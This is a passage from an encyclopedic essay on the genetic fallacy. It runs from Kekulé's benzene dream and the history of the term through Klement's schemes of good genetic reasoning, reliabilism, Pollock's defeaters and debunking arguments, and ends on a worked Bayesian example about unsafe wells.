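# The genetic fallacy and when a belief's origin counts as evidence

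## What the genetic fallacy is and where the term came from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim or an argument by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, or origin, not genes. Someone commits the fallacy if they reject an idea because a bad person thought of it, when that person's character has no bearing on the idea. Logicians have used the term since about the 1930s, and they usually class the mistake as a fallacy of relevance, meaning that the reason given is beside the point. Many philosophers now accept that some appeals to origin are good reasoning, but they disagree about which ones.

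A common example comes from chemistry. In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in a molecule of benzene form a closed ring. At a celebration in Berlin 25 years later, he said the idea had come to him in a dream. He had dozed off by the fire while working on a textbook, and saw atoms twisting in long snakelike rows until one of the snakes seized its own tail. According to *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in the online catalogue Fallacy Files, the dream is not evidence for or against the ring.

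The history mostly bears this out. The historian of chemistry Rocke points out in *It Began with a Daydream* that anyone who knew the rules of the day could draw more than 200 structures for six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. The hard part was defending one of them with data, and the data changed. Early in 1862, the probable date of the dream, chemists thought that benzene came in two isomers (compounds with the same atoms in a different arrangement). Rocke thinks that no ring hypothesis could have survived that and the other supposed facts of the time. In 1863 and 1864, several chemists showed that these findings were wrong. The evidence began to suggest that benzene had one form, that replacing one of its hydrogen atoms also gave one form, and that replacing two gave three, as a ring predicts. The case for the ring went from hopeless to fairly good in about two years, and the dream had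 no part in the change.

Some scholars suspect that Kekulé made up the dream, though Rocke is inclined to believe him. Benzene has the same structure whether or not he had the dream. Kekulé seems to have understood that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, since in the same speech he urged his audience to learn to dream but to test their dreams before publishing them, as Sutton recounts in *Chemistry World*.

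### Claims, arguments and support

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "benzene is a ring". To believe a claim is to take it to be true. An argument is a group of claims in which some, the premises, give reasons for another, the conclusion.

In Sutton's summary, Kekulé's argument went roughly like this. If benzene were an open chain, replacing one hydrogen atom with a chlorine atom should produce two isomers. Chemists find only one, so benzene is not an open chain. This argument is valid, which means that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. A valid argument can still have false premises, and then its conclusion may be false. A valid argument with true premises is called sound.

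Getting from "not an open chain" to "a ring" takes a weaker kind of reasoning. The ring gives the right number of isomers, which counts in its favour, but some other shape might give the same number. Such support is real but defeasible, meaning that further information can remove it. The philosopher Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of someone who sees a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and infers that he will buy something. The inference is reasonable until the observer notices that the man is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. The original premise is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion. In contrast, no extra premise can make a valid argument invalid.

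The benzene ring is a similar case. Critics noticed that if single and double bonds alternate around the ring, replacing the hydrogen on two neighbouring carbon atoms should give two versions of the compound, one with a single bond between those atoms and one with a double bond. Only one version was known, which was evidence against the ring as Kekulé had drawn it. He replied in 1872 that the bonds keep switching places.

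### Four questions about an origin

People who argue over whether an idea's origin matters may be asking different questions. One is whether a claim is true. Benzene had its structure long before Kekulé dreamed about it, and nothing about his dream could change that.

Another is whether a particular person is justified in believing the claim, meaning that they have good enough grounds for it. Here origins look much more relevant. If Kekulé had become certain of the ring in 1862 because of the dream alone, he would have been more or less right but would have had no good reason for his certainty. Sigmund Freud criticized religion in this way. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) recounts that he traced the belief that good and evil get their due after death to people's need to make their own helplessness tolerable, and concluded that they are not justified in holding it. Even if he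 was right about the psychology, there could still be an afterlife.

The fallacy can also involve judging whether an argument is sound. *Genetic Fallacy*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Bradley Dowden, describes a friend who is explaining a senator's reasons for redrawing her state's political districts and mentions that the idea came to the senator in a dream. The listener interrupts to say that there must be something wrong with the senator's reasons. But the friend was already giving those reasons, and anyone can check them without knowing where the idea came from.

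Finally, people ask whether a practice is good now. T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning* gives the example of someone who objects to wedding rings on the ground that they originally symbolized the ankle chains that stopped wives from running away. Even if the history is correct, people who wear rings today have their own reasons, and whether the custom is sexist depends on what it means and does today. If the old meaning had survived, it would be fair to object to the custom, but the objection would be to its present meaning.

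The same mistake can be used to defend a practice. Erol's *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument* examines the argument that fear of foreigners is normal because it has evolutionary roots, and that there is therefore nothing wrong with it. This fear may once have protected small groups from attack and disease. Erol replies that conditions have changed, and that a trait's usefulness in the distant past does not justify acting on it now.

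### Where the term came from

Writers on the subject usually credit the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). Mortimer Adler had used a similar phrase in 1926, when he accused Will Durant of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a review of Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for *The Nation*. According to Klement, the term at first referred only to a misuse of scientific method, that of confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history.

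The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms that philosophers came to use to describe this confusion. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking is vague and fluctuating, and skips steps that a complete logical account would need. He left the study of real thinking to psychology. The theory of knowledge, in his view, deals with a tidied-up substitute that he called a rational reconstruction. Its closest real-life counterpart is the form in which a mathematician publishes a proof, as opposed to the way the mathematician found it. He called the finding the "context of discovery" and the presenting the "context of justification". He also set aside facts about scientists that are not part of the content of science, such as that astronomers are often musical.

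The idea was not wholly new. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, notes that Karl Popper had separated questions of fact from questions of validity in 1934, and that the two men corresponded about it. There may have been a political motive as well. Reichenbach was an exile from Germany when he wrote the book, and Ward quotes a suggestion by the philosopher Ronald Giere that the distinction mattered to him partly because it ruled out any division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. On Reichenbach's view a physicist's ancestry has no bearing on whether the physics is any good. (Giere's suggestion is itself about an origin, and the distinction could be a good or a bad one whatever Reichenbach's reasons for drawing it.)

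Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach's context of justification covers only the orderly description of a scientist's reasoning, logical errors included. On this reading, judging whether the reasoning is good falls outside the contexts of both discovery and justification, though most readers place it in the context of justification. Later philosophers tried to simplify the distinction. The simplest version, which Aufrecht takes from Paul Hoyningen-Huene, separates two questions about any claim: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? But a single fact sometimes answers both. Ward borrows the example of a driver who thinks the car needs servicing because it is making a clunking noise. The noise caused the belief and is also a good reason for it.

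In 1963 Wesley Salmon defined the fallacy in Reichenbach's terms, as treating things from the context of discovery "as if they belonged to the context of justification". Klement cites Goudge's *The genetic fallacy* (1961), among others, for the broadest use of the term, which is confusing a thing's origin with its nature, whether or not the thing is a belief. The wedding-ring objection fits this sense much better than Salmon's. Klement finds that writers today mostly keep the term for judgments about beliefs and theories, scientific or otherwise.

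### What the textbooks disagree about

Even within that usage, textbooks differ, first over whether the fallacy includes favourable judgements. Of the logic texts that Klement surveys, three count any verdict based on an origin as a possible instance, whether favourable or not, and three count only rejections. In later teaching material, Erol and the Fallacy Files include endorsements, while Dowden's LibreTexts chapter covers only attempts to discredit.

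The narrower definition is hard to defend. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive does not show that the position is wrong. If she instead takes the position even though it costs her campaign donations, she is brave, but that does not make her right. Both inferences fail for the same reason, so it seems arbitrary to count only the first as a genetic fallacy. Klement shows that S. Morris Engel's textbook *With Good Reason* has this problem. Engel defines the fallacy as an attempt to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, but his explanation that "how an idea originated is irrelevant to its viability" would apply equally to arguments that praise the source.

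Sources also disagree about how the genetic fallacy relates to the ad hominem argument, which answers a claim or argument by citing the character, conduct or interests of the person who made it. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1953) classifies the genetic fallacy as a form of ad hominem. The web essay *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* instead classifies ad hominem and the appeal to authority as forms of the genetic fallacy. The second arrangement makes more sense, because a person is only one kind of origin, and some genetic fallacies, such as the complaint about ankle chains, don't involve anyone's character.

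Dowden gives the example of a US president who dismisses a senator's criticism of his handling of an international crisis as "politically motivated". Dowden accepts "ad hominem", "genetic fallacy" or "avoiding the issue" as a correct label for this reply. The choice of label matters little, because Douglas Walton's tests for when an attack on an arguer is fair work equally well with any of them.

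Some definitions include an important qualification. Dowden calls an attempt to discredit a claim by its origin a fallacy "when such a criticism is irrelevant to the claim". The Fallacy Files entry makes an exception for history that is relevant to an idea's present value. Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, limits the charge to conclusions that rest "solely" on an origin. Once "irrelevant" is part of the definition, nobody can deny that the genetic fallacy is a fallacy. But the definition no longer helps anyone spot one, since you would first have to know which origins are relevant.

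Klement uses "genetic reasoning" as a neutral term for any attempt to support or discredit a belief or argument by citing how it came about. Such reasoning can be good, but it commits the genetic fallacy when the origin cited does not support the conclusion drawn from it. People often disagree about whether a given case is fallacious. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, defends the argument that the psychological origins of religious belief count against it, which philosophers have called fallacious, but grants that those origins would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence that God exists.

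### The argument that origins are irrelevant

The usual case for calling genetic reasoning a fallacy rests on the following short argument, which Klement illustrates with a cat on a mat.

1. Whether a claim is true depends on its content and on how things are. If the cat is on the mat, the claim that the cat is on the mat is true.
2. How someone came to believe the claim is no part of its content. The content is the same for a priest and a convict, and the same whether the belief came from looking at the mat or from a blow to the head.
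3. So the origin of the belief does not determine whether the claim is true.
4. So the origin is irrelevant to whether the claim is true, and is no evidence either way.

Similarly, an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and neither condition involves the class, sex or politics of the person giving it.

Truth does seem to depend on content, but the claim that origin is never part of content has exceptions, and Klement mentions a few. If someone believes that perception caused this very belief, the belief's history determines whether it is true. On some theories of meaning, a word's history also helps determine what it refers to. These cases are unusual, and the cat example is not one of them.

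Later accounts dispute the last step, from "does not determine truth" to "is no evidence of truth", which is easy to take without noticing. Erol says that there is no necessary link between an origin and a justification, and goes straight on to say that Hitler's part in designing the Volkswagen Beetle has nothing to do with the quality of the car. Many things are related without being necessarily linked, though Erol may well be right about the Beetle. Scalambrino is more careful and says only that a claim's origin "need not determine" its truth-value.

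*Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* oddly mixes the two positions. It flatly denies that the origin of a proposition has any bearing on its truth, then grants that facts about a source can be very good reasons to believe or disbelieve something, though not reasons why it is true. That distinction is correct, but it applies to most evidence. The isomer counts are evidence that benzene is a ring because its structure determines the counts, not because the counts make it a ring. Beliefs can be evidence in the same way when the facts produce them, as a cat on a mat tends to produce the belief that there is a cat on the mat. Klement's schemes for good genetic reasoning start from this point.

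Even the dream is a slightly less clear case than the textbooks make it. Kekulé knew of earlier papers with ring-like drawings, including a hexagonal symbol that Auguste Laurent had published in 1854, and Rocke allows that one of these may have left an impression that surfaced after long work on the problem. A hunch from the leading structural chemist of the day was probably more likely to be right than a structure picked at random from 200, though perhaps not by much. Once the isomer counts were in, chemists no longer needed the hunch as evidence.

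## When the cause of a belief is evidence for or against it

If a cat on a mat causes someone to believe that there is a cat on the mat, the belief's origin is an excellent sign that the belief is true. Klement builds his account of good genetic reasoning on cases like this one, using two ideas from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. According to causal theories of knowledge, people typically know something when the fact helped to cause their belief in it. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified only if it came from a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Klement's example of a highly reliable process is looking at a medium-sized object in broad daylight, from three to ten feet away, with 20/20 vision.

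Philosophers dispute both theories, but Klement's point about logic doesn't depend on either. If a process nearly always produces true beliefs, a belief it produced is probably true, whatever justification turns out to be.

### Klement's eight schemes

Klement describes eight schemes, or general patterns, of good genetic reasoning. In the paraphrases below, the believer is Ann.

1. The fact that makes Ann's belief true helped to cause it. So the belief is true. (Deductively valid.)
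2. Ann's belief came from a reliable process. So it is true. (Inductively strong.)
3. A fact that makes Ann's belief false helped to cause it. So the belief is false. (Deductively valid.)
4. Ann's belief came from an anti-reliable process, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. So it is false. (Inductively strong.)
5. Some other fact helped to cause Ann's belief, and that fact makes the belief likely or certain to be true. So it is true. (Valid if the other fact makes the belief certain, strong if it only makes it likely.)
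6. The best explanation of Ann's belief is that the fact that would make it true helped to cause it. So the belief is true. (As strong as the case for the explanation.)
7. The best explanation of Ann's belief is that it came from a reliable process. So it is true. (As strong as the case for the explanation and the reliability of the process allow.)
8. Someone has argued that Ann's belief is true because a certain explanation of it is the best one. But that explanation is not the best one. So the argument is unsound. (Deductively valid.)

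An argument is inductively strong if true premises would make its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Even good eyesight sometimes misleads people, so an argument from a reliable process can have true premises and a false conclusion. The two "best explanation" schemes have a further weakness because the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be wrong. Klement calls some of these weaker patterns valid too, in a looser sense.

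The fifth scheme covers beliefs that the fact itself could not have caused. For example, Ann might expect rain because she has seen storm clouds. The rain hasn't fallen yet, so it can't have caused her belief, but the clouds did, and they make rain likely.

Further evidence can defeat even an inductively strong argument. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, compares a belief produced by a process that is right 90% of the time to a marble drawn from an urn in which 90% of the marbles are white. Before you look at the marble, you have good reason to think it is white. If you then see that it is black, what you know about the urn hardly matters. In the same way, direct evidence about a claim can outweigh a belief's origin, whether that origin is good or bad.

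### Assuming what the argument should prove

Suppose you doubt that the cat is on the mat, and someone tells you that Ann's belief that it's there must be true because the cat's being there caused it. Nobody could know this without already knowing that the cat is on the mat, and anyone who knows that doesn't need the argument about Ann. Klement accepts that his first scheme is therefore open to the charge of begging the question, which means assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. The scheme for beliefs caused by a contrary fact has the same problem.

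The "best explanation" version does better because it starts from a fact that both sides accept, that Ann has the belief. Suppose she has just left the room where the mat is, her eyesight is good, and the cat often sleeps there. The cat's presence is the best explanation of her belief, so you can conclude that the cat is probably there without looking at the mat yourself.

Klement grants that this version doesn't completely escape the charge, because it may be hard to show that the fact best explains a belief without presupposing the fact. This is a small worry for the belief that there is a cat on a mat, because people have checked mats many times and know what usually causes that belief. It is a bigger worry for beliefs about moral truths or gods, where the two sides have no agreed set of checked cases to learn from.

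### Why a bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false

Klement argues that an unreliable origin usually doesn't count against a belief as much as a reliable one counts for it. He gives the example of the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose Ann asks it whether the corner shop is open and gets a yes. She has no good reason to believe that the shop is open, but it is just as likely to be open as it was before she asked. Wishful thinking is similar, because wanting something to be true doesn't make it less likely.

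Finding that the fact did not cause the belief may undermine the belief even less. Ann may believe the cat is on the mat because she remembers that it is usually there at this time of day. The cat's current location had no effect on her belief, but the belief may well be true and may even be justified.

To infer from a belief's origin that it is false, a critic usually has to show that it came from an anti-reliable process, one that tends to produce false beliefs. Klement thinks such processes are rare in real life. Examples would be mirrors set up so that a cat under the mat seems to be on top of it, or a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. McBrayer adds a car in which the factory installed the fuel float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty and "empty" when it is full. A driver who knows about this fault can learn a lot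 by believing the opposite of what the gauge shows, but could learn nothing from the gauge if its wire had snapped.

This makes it hard to reject a claim because of the class, sex or politics of the people who believe it. Klement says that such arguments fail unless the beliefs those people form are very likely to be untrue. He mentions a possible case from Margaret Crouch, who suggests reading certain feminist authors as arguing that men often form beliefs in male-biased ways, and that these ways usually lead to false beliefs. If they are right, a man's sex could be evidence against some of his claims, though Crouch sees serious problems with the argument. Showing that a group is biased would not be enough, because a biased process can still produce mostly true beliefs.

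Very specific claims are an important exception. In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology, Elliott Sober imagines deciding how many people are in his classroom by drawing from an urn that holds a hundred slips with different numbers on them. He draws 78 and announces that exactly 78 people are present. Sober agrees that nobody can deduce from this that he is wrong, since 78 people might happen to be there. But it is reasonable to infer from how he got the number that he is probably wrong. He contrasts this with a colleague who carefully counts the people in her own class and gets 104. She is probably right, because the number of people in the room influenced her answer.

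McBrayer's view is compatible with Sober's, although the two seem to conflict. McBrayer holds that a source with no correlation with truth or falsehood has no bearing on whether a belief is true. Suppose that the class could be any of a hundred sizes, all equally likely. The chance that it has exactly 78 people is 1 in 100 both before and after the draw. So Sober is right that his belief is probably false, but the draw didn't make it any less likely, as McBrayer holds. Learning about the urn should change the estimate only of someone who had assumed that Sober counted the people in the class. That person should go from near certainty to 1 in 100, because Sober's announcement was no evidence of the class's size.

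Klement's example of an astrologer works the same way. He counts trust in a very detailed prediction about someone's life as anti-reliable. Trust in a vague prediction, such as that the person will have difficulties at work, is only unreliable, because so many events would make it true. By his definition Sober's urn is anti-reliable too, since it produces mostly false beliefs. But neither the urn nor the astrologer leads people away from the truth the way the reversed fuel gauge does. If the astrologer predicted that Ann would *not* marry a red-haired dentist next March, the prediction would almost certainly come true, even though the astrologer would know no more about the future. So when a claim comes from a worthless source, what you should believe depends on how likely the claim was without that source. A detailed story is probably false if there is no other evidence for it, but the answer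 to a yes-or-no question may still be uncertain.

### Arguing from a belief to its own truth

People seldom know for certain how a belief arose, even one of their own. Usually they look for the explanation that best fits what they know, which philosophers call abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees footprints on a beach and concludes that a person walked there recently reasons this way. Klement is most interested in abductions that explain a belief, where the best explanation implies that the belief is true or probably true. He calls these self-referential abductions and thinks philosophers have neglected them.

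Writing in 2002, Klement supposes that someone asks him where the 2004 Summer Olympics will take place. He is convinced, correctly, that the answer is Athens, but he can't remember reading or hearing it. He knows that he is very unlikely to have got such a belief by guessing or asking a Magic 8 Ball. The best explanation of his conviction is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in some similarly reliable way, so the belief is probably true. The argument has to appeal to a reliable process because the games, still two years away, could not have caused his belief.

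In another example, a mathematician finishes an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether she has really proved it. She reminds herself that she is good at this and rarely accepts a faulty proof, so the best explanation of why the proof looks right to her is that it is right. She is using genetic reasoning to reassure herself, though the proof itself isn't genetic reasoning because it has nothing to do with her history. Klement suggests that reflective people do something like this almost all the time, even when they first reached a conclusion by ordinary deduction or induction.

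Some arguments about morality and religion follow the same pattern. Different people have fairly similar moral intuitions, meaning judgments about right and wrong that seem true to them without argument. Perhaps the best explanation is that there are objective moral truths and people can somehow detect them. Likewise, whole communities have believed that the Christian scriptures describe the life of a real man. Perhaps the best explanation is that Jesus lived a life something like the one in the scriptures, and that people described it and passed the story on. Klement endorses neither argument and calls his versions crude, but he has often heard students defend Christianity this way, as Ronald Reagan reportedly did.

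These arguments vary a lot in strength, depending on how likely people would be to hold the belief if it were false. Klement would hardly have been so sure that the games were going to Athens if they had been going somewhere else. The moral intuitions are weaker evidence, because people who have to live together might come to agree about murder and theft even if there are no objective moral truths. With Christianity, it depends on which belief you want to explain. A real preacher with followers would explain the stories about a preacher well, but it takes much more to show that real miracles best explain the stories about miracles.

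### Replying with a rival explanation

If someone uses the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true, it is fair to reply with a different explanation of the belief. A person who defends a moral theory by appealing to her intuitions may hear that her culture or human evolution explains them better. Someone who gives the argument about Christianity may hear that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains why so many people have believed it for so long. Klement argues that these replies need not be fallacious, even though they look like textbook examples of the genetic fallacy, because they attack the premise that the truth of the belief best explains why people hold it. He suggests that this may shed some light on Freud's account of religion and Nietzsche's of morality, though he doesn't defend either.

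If the reply succeeds, the argument from the belief fails, but the belief may still be true and there may be other arguments for it. A critic who concludes that the belief is false commits the genetic fallacy. So does a critic who rejects an argument because of where a belief came from when the argument never relied on anyone's beliefs. "You only think that because of how your parents raised you" is a fair answer to "I wouldn't feel so strongly about this if it weren't wrong", but not to someone who argues that a practice is wrong because it makes people ill and who has medical records to support the claim.

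The common consent argument for the existence of God is a developed argument of this kind. As Kelly (2011) describes them in *Consensus Gentium*, its proponents hold that the fact that belief in God is widespread is evidence that God exists. *The Common Consent Argument* treats it as an inference to the best explanation, and stresses that nobody supposes human opinion makes God exist. McBrayer describes a reply by Joseph Bulbulia, who argues from scientific accounts of religion that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not it was true. If so, the popularity of the belief is no evidence either way. McBrayer thinks this reply achieves little, because virtually no believers give the popularity of their belief as a reason for it. Even if that is true of most believers, proponents of the common consent argument do give this reason, and Bulbulia's is the right kind of reply to them.

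A rival explanation also has to break the link between the belief and the fact, and many don't. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so. That explanation doesn't compete with one that mentions the Earth and the Sun, since the teachers learned it from books ultimately based on astronomers' observations. As McBrayer points out, a belief has a whole chain of causes, and no single one of them is *the* cause. So saying that someone got their morals or religion from their parents settles little until you know where the parents, and the people before them, got theirs.

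Klement thinks his account helps explain why people, including trained logicians, are bothered when someone traces one of their beliefs to a cause other than its truth. They would have no reason to be bothered if origins were always irrelevant.

### Whether these arguments are really inductions

Klement considers the objection that his examples of abduction are ordinary inductions from a track record. He may trust his belief about Athens because beliefs he held this firmly have usually been right, and the mathematician may trust her proof because most of the proofs she accepted after careful checking were sound. Neither argument seems to include a premise about causes.

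Klement doesn't mind if people call these inferences inductions. Philosophers disagree about whether abduction is a form of induction or the other way round, and the footprints fit either description, since a walker is the best explanation largely because walkers made nearly all the footprints whose origin we know. But he denies that the causes become irrelevant. The mathematician's record supports her new proof only if there is a real connection between her accepting proofs and their being sound, and the obvious connection is that her way of checking them is reliable. Her record may also be a poor guide to this proof if she checked it under great stress, short of time or under pressure to publish.

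The point about stress is the more convincing of the two. Many people rely on a weather app's track record without knowing what produced it, and they don't seem to be reasoning about causes. But if they learn that the app lost its data feed this morning, they should stop relying on its record, which makes sense only if the process behind the forecasts mattered all along.

### Which process produced the belief?

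Klement's schemes refer to the process that produced a belief as if there were only one, but the same event can be described as many different processes. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is one near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to endlessly many types. One type is using eyesight, which is fairly reliable. Another is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although the obstruction here is a transparent window. In *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) adds forming a belief about a maple tree by sight while wearing clean Converse shoes.

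Conee and Feldman want a general rule for which type counts. It isn't enough to pick whichever type gives the right verdict in each case, just as "the suitable type of horse wins" is not much of a theory of horse racing if you identify the suitable horses by seeing which ones won. They think the prospects for a general rule are "worse than bleak".

Reliabilists have looked to common sense and psychology for a rule that settles how to describe the process behind a belief. Beddor describes experiments in which Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants used the same verb, so people often agree on how to describe a process. In a follow-up, one group's ratings of how reliable the characters' ways of forming beliefs were correlated strongly with another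 group's ratings of how justified the beliefs were. But everyday descriptions may be too broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance is enough to tell you that there is a tree in the backyard, but not how many leaves it has. Jack Lyons instead draws on cognitive science and identifies the process with the mind's information-processing procedure together with whatever affects how it runs, such as lighting and attention. According to Beddor, philosophers are still debating whether any of these replies completely succeeds.

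Klement mentions the problem only to set it aside, which he can do for much of his account. Reliabilists think that reliability is what makes a belief justified, so they need a fact about which type counts. Klement needs only an estimate of how likely a belief is to be true, given what one knows about its origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports the reliabilist Alvin Goldman's example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Smith's identification of the tree is also an easy case, because every sensible description of how she made it gives a high success rate.

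A problem arises when sensible descriptions of a belief's source give different rates of accuracy. McBrayer discusses the theory that the human mind has a module for detecting agents, or beings with minds, and that it errs towards false alarms. If you hear a rustle in the bushes, it makes you think that something is there. Some scholars trace belief in gods and spirits to this module. The module is usually right about other people, and if you judge it by that record, a belief in God that came from it gains support. But if you count only beliefs about beings such as fairies, goblins and trolls, its record looks terrible.

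One sensible policy is to keep dividing the cases as long as doing so changes the success rate. This is roughly James Beebe's answer to the generality problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. The policy favours putting unseen beings in a separate class, because there is little reason to expect people to detect them as well as they detect their neighbours. But then we need to know how often beliefs about unseen beings are true, and believers and atheists will disagree about whether belief in God is a false alarm. The genetic argument can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on the answer as a premise.

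### Finding out what caused a belief

Even if we agree on which processes are reliable, we still have to know which one produced a given belief. Sometimes this is easy. McBrayer believes that China is building a replica of the *Titanic*, and he knows that he read it in a news article. It is harder to tell with someone who believes that God loves them. They may have sensed a loving presence nearby, learned it from their parents or church, worked it out through philosophy, or had a religious experience. Two people in the same church may hold the belief for different reasons, and an argument that one of these processes is unreliable doesn't undermine a belief that came from another.

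On Klement's account, people usually find the causes of beliefs by abduction, so in practice most arguments from a reliable or unreliable process are arguments from the best explanation. This puts the same burden on critics as on believers. A critic who traces a belief to wishful thinking has to show that wishful thinking explains it better than the alternatives, not just that believers want it to be true. Most parents want their children to be healthy, for example, but most of those who believe their children are healthy have also observed them, and those observations may explain the belief better.

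## Undermining a belief without showing it false

Suppose a critic shows that someone believes in life after death only out of wishful thinking. This is no evidence that death is the end, but it does show that the belief lacks the better grounds the believer thought it had. The philosopher John Pollock developed a useful way to describe this problem.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is information that makes it unreasonable to keep accepting the conclusion of a defeasible argument. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* divides defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to conclude that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan rebuts this conclusion. An ornithologist's statement that some swans aren't white also rebuts it, though the statement is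 weaker evidence than the sighting.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Suppose that Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some swans aren't white, and Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word is then no longer a good reason to believe that some swans aren't white. But Simon hasn't said anything about swans, and Herbert could be right by accident. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) gives another example. An object's looking red is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. It stops being a good reason if you learn that a red light is shining on the object, but the object may still be red, since red things also look red under a red light.

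An undercutting defeater can still affect what you should believe about swans. Suppose Herbert says that not all swans are white, and Simon says that Herbert is incompetent. If you had seen only white swans before Herbert spoke, Simon's remark removes Herbert's objection, and it is reasonable again to think that all swans are white. The support for that belief comes from the swans you saw, not from Herbert's incompetence. If you had never seen a swan, you should go back to having no opinion. If someone else shows you a black swan, Herbert's competence no longer matters, because in Pollock's theory a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it.

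A bad origin is usually an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens your reason for holding a belief without giving you a reason to think the belief is false. The exceptions are processes that tend to get things wrong, like the reversed fuel gauge, which give you a reason to believe the opposite.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument uses a belief's origin as an undercutting defeater. In the standard form of the argument, S is a person and p is the claim S believes.

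1. X explains S's belief that p. (The causal premise.)
2. X does not track the truth about p. (The epistemic premise.)
3. S has no independent support for p.
4. So S's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, states only the causal and epistemic premises, but he reads the causal premise strictly enough to rule out independent support for the belief. His simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. On some theories of justification, such an influence does not undermine the belief's justification while the believer is unaware of it. Kahane thinks that on any plausible theory she must give up the belief once she finds out.

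The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that are unrelated to its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His modest musical talent therefore helps explain his belief, but it is no reason to doubt the theory. According to Kahane, the suspect cause has to explain the belief in a way that excludes any role for factors that track the truth.

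Kahane's other example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's painful skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing, explains his views about alienation, the estrangement he thought workers suffer under capitalism. But the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had other reasons to believe. Or it may have given him the idea, and he then looked for and found good reasons, and went on believing because of them. The debunking argument fails in both cases. It could succeed only if the disease also explains why he found his reasons convincing.

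To assess the epistemic premise, it helps to ask what the person would have believed if the facts had been different. Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think the same if he did the opposite. Tim Mulgan makes a similar point about philosophers. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers regard people's reluctance to plug in as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Mulgan observes that many undergraduates don't find the objection convincing, and that few of these students become philosophers. If he is right, philosophers might agree about the machine even if the objection were a bad one.

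The epistemic premise also depends on there being a truth to track. This matters in ethics, where some philosophers argue that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Kahane points out that this argument works only against people who think moral truths are independent of human attitudes. If values come from our attitudes, there is no independent truth that our evolved beliefs could fail to match.

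One objection to the premise about independent support is that if Marx gave reasons for his views, we should examine those reasons and ignore his skin disease. Kahane replies that this confuses whether someone's belief *is* justified with whether it *could* be. He adds that reasons eventually run out. It is hard to see what independent principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself, which seems to rest on intuition alone. If someone debunks the intuition behind such a belief, there may be nothing left to support it, so debunking arguments have more force in disputes about basic values than in disputes about the structure of benzene.

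Kahane and Derek Parfit disagree about how much such an argument can achieve. Most people would prefer a great pain in the past to a smaller one in the future, and evolution offers an obvious explanation. Parfit thinks this explanation counts neither for nor against the preference being justified, except that people can no longer cite how common the preference is as evidence for it. Kahane thinks the explanation can also make people unjustified in believing that the preference is rational, if their only ground is that it seems rational. He agrees with Parfit that the preference itself might still be rational.

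### An example with numbers

Suppose 30% of the wells in a region are unsafe, and Ann believes hers is one of them. How much her belief should affect anyone else's opinion depends on how likely she would be to believe this if the well were unsafe, and how likely if it were safe.

Say that Ann has tasted the water. Of well owners who do this, 80% of those with unsafe wells and 20% of those with safe wells come to believe that their well is unsafe. Out of 1,000 wells, 300 are unsafe and 240 of their owners believe it. The other 700 are safe, but 140 of their owners also think they are unsafe. So 240 of the 380 worried owners are right, and the chance that Ann's well is unsafe is 63%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' theorem is:

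(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.63

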